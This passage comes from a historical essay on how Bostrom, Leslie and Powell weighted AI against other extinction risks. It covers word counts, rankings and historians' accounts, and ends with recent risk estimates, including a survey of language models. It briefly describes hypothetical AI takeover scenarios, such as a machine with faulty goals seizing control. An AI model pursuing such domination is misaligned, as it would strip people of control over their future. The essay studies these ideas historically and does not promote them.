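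Bostrom took the danger from AI more seriously than Powell or Leslie did, but wrote the least about it in these three works. His entry on superintelligence has 89 words, compared with 152 for nuclear war, which he ranked second, and 276 for physics disasters. Only natural disease and runaway warming, which he ranked near the bottom, get fewer words. Powell, who showed little concern about robots, wrote 242 words about them, and Leslie wrote 110 about computers of every kind.

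Bostrom also wrote about AI outside the short entry. Another of his categories, "shrieks", covers futures in which some advanced form of humanity survives but achieves only a small part of what would be desirable. Superhuman machine intelligence plays some part in all three of its named scenarios. In one, a human mind copied into a computer improves itself until it can dominate everybody else. In another, a machine with faulty goals takes over. In the third, a small group controls the first superintelligence and uses it to impose the group's values on the world. A count of entries would therefore give AI more weight than the 89-word entry suggests.

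Bostrom also left gamma-ray bursts, solar flares, giant volcanoes, loss of biodiversity and religious doomsdays out of the bangs because he judged them too unlikely to kill everyone. Discover had used more than a quarter of its words on those subjects. Bostrom thought that natural dangers had not wiped out the species in hundreds of thousands of years, while people were now doing things that nobody had done before. If he is right, a list that gives equal space to volcanoes and AI makes AI look less important than it is.

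Bostrom's references suggest that the longer discussion of AI came from outside the lists of extinction risks. He cites Leslie's book when discussing plutonium stocks, past mass extinctions and the ethics of extinction, but it is not among the eight works he cites on superintelligence.

Bostrom also warned that films and novels may distort people's sense of what is likely, which he called "good-story bias". We see many films in which heroes fight off robot warriors and hardly any in which humanity suddenly dies out, so a robot war may seem more realistic than it is. Powell's boredom with robot films shows that familiarity can also have the opposite effect, and neither reaction depends on evidence about machines.

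Bostrom's *Extinction, Human* still offers no remedy specific to AI, although it lists an AI takeover among the main threats and moves physics disasters, asteroids and runaway warming to a group of "lesser risks". It recommends a catalogue of threatening objects for asteroids, vaccines and drugs for disease, and defence systems for nanotechnology. AI is covered only by a general recommendation to slow down dangerous applications, which also applies to other hazards.

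### The later lists by Leslie and Powell

In October 2002, some months after Bostrom's paper came out, Leslie (2002), in *'Doom soon' scenarios*, discussed pollution, biological warfare and the vacuum disaster as three ways humanity might soon die out. He did not mention computers. This suggests that they were not among his first choices, though he had room for only three and may still have been worried about them.

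This article is also good evidence that writers didn't always give the most space to the hazards they thought most likely. Leslie thought biological warfare the most likely of the three, and gave it about 230 words. He gave nearly 500 to the vacuum disaster, which he said might be illusory and could not happen within the next decade. He explained that accelerators were still several million times too weak to exceed the energies cosmic rays reach naturally, but that physicists had discussed using lasers to reach far higher energies. The cosmologist Martin Rees had written that caution should be "urged (if not enforced)", and Leslie favoured enforcing it.

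In 2010, AI still did not have a leading place in the catalogues. Powell (2010), in *30 Ways the World Could End*, added ten new dangers to his original twenty and reassessed the old ones. He put the robot takeover in a group whose likelihood nobody could determine, along with alien invasion, divine intervention and the possibility that life is a dream. He replaced its 242-word entry with a 19-word sentence saying that the technology needed for a robot takeover or a nanotechnology disaster had made "only modest progress since 2000".

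Powell's thirtieth danger, "Information overload", was a second entry about machines. It covered the singularity, which he knew from Ray Kurzweil rather than Vinge. He described it as the moment when human and machine intelligence become indistinguishable, and reported Kurzweil's date of 2045 and the psychologist Steven Pinker's view that such forecasts resemble old predictions of domed cities. Powell called the odds "indeterminate, but likely", because people were already starting to merge with machines. As in 2000, he took the prospect of people merging with machines more seriously than that of machines taking over.

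The new list also includes the replacement of humans by genetically modified people. Powell thought they might outcompete the rest of us peacefully, and he rated the odds as high because he thought changes to inherited DNA were almost inevitable. Moravec had made much the same argument about machines.

Powell had noticed that doomsdays go in and out of fashion. He recalled that people worried about nuclear war in the 1980s, asteroids in the 1990s and biological terrorism after the attacks of 2001. The order and length of entries in a magazine must partly reflect what its readers have been hearing about, and in 2010 they had heard little about dangerous AI.

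Leslie returned to the subject in a 2010 article, whose abstract names germ warfare and environmental collapse and refers to the rest only as "many another factor". Two examples are too few to give a ranking, but they match the ones he chose in 2002.

### What historians say

Historians have been more interested in how human extinction became a subject of study than in how much space each danger received. *Existential risk and human extinction* (Moynihan, 2020) traces the subject to three developments that began in the Enlightenment. Geologists showed that the Earth had a violent past, researchers studying populations treated humanity as one vulnerable species among others, and probability theory allowed people to assess distant dangers. These developments help explain why the lists so often included impacts, eruptions and plagues, since speculation about thinking machines had no comparable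 scientific record behind it.

Beard and Torres say that by the early 2000s scientists had identified artificial intelligence as one of several new threats, along with biological weapons, nanotechnology and physics experiments. They regard Leslie and Rees as important forerunners of the field. They think Bostrom's paper was new largely because of its concern with humanity's whole potential, which they connect with transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to overcome their biological limits. In their account, enthusiasts hoped that machine intelligence and nanotechnology would greatly improve the world, and gradually noticed that these technologies might also destroy it.

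This fits the history of the computer entry quite well. Warnings about nuclear weapons came from scientists who regretted what they had built, while many of the people who wrote most about superhuman machines wanted to build them. Leslie learned of the danger partly from researchers who did not consider it one. But the explanation doesn't cover Joy, who had little enthusiasm for superhuman machines, or Good, who by 1959 had warned of extermination.

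The whole field was also very small, so AI received only a share of very little attention. Bostrom (2009) still counted only "three serious books and one major paper" on existential risks in recent years, and one of the books was Leslie's.

AI has since drawn more attention. An essay in Salon (2023) argued that people were discussing human extinction more widely than ever, mainly because of AI and climate change. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in *AI going rogue*, describe how the danger from AI moved from a niche debate to the front of public discussion, and examine the assumptions behind it. Writers now also estimate the risk from AI separately. Torres (2025) cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of about a one in ten chance of an existential catastrophe from AI within a century, and Yudkowsky's estimate of a more than 95 per cent chance of annihilation.

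In November 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* reported 241 AI models' estimates of how likely future AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. An earlier survey had asked 1,321 AI researchers the same question. Longer reasoning hardly changed the models' estimates but made them less certain, mostly toward higher risk. The models learned from what people have written, so their answers are probably better evidence of how much people now discuss the danger than of how large it is.
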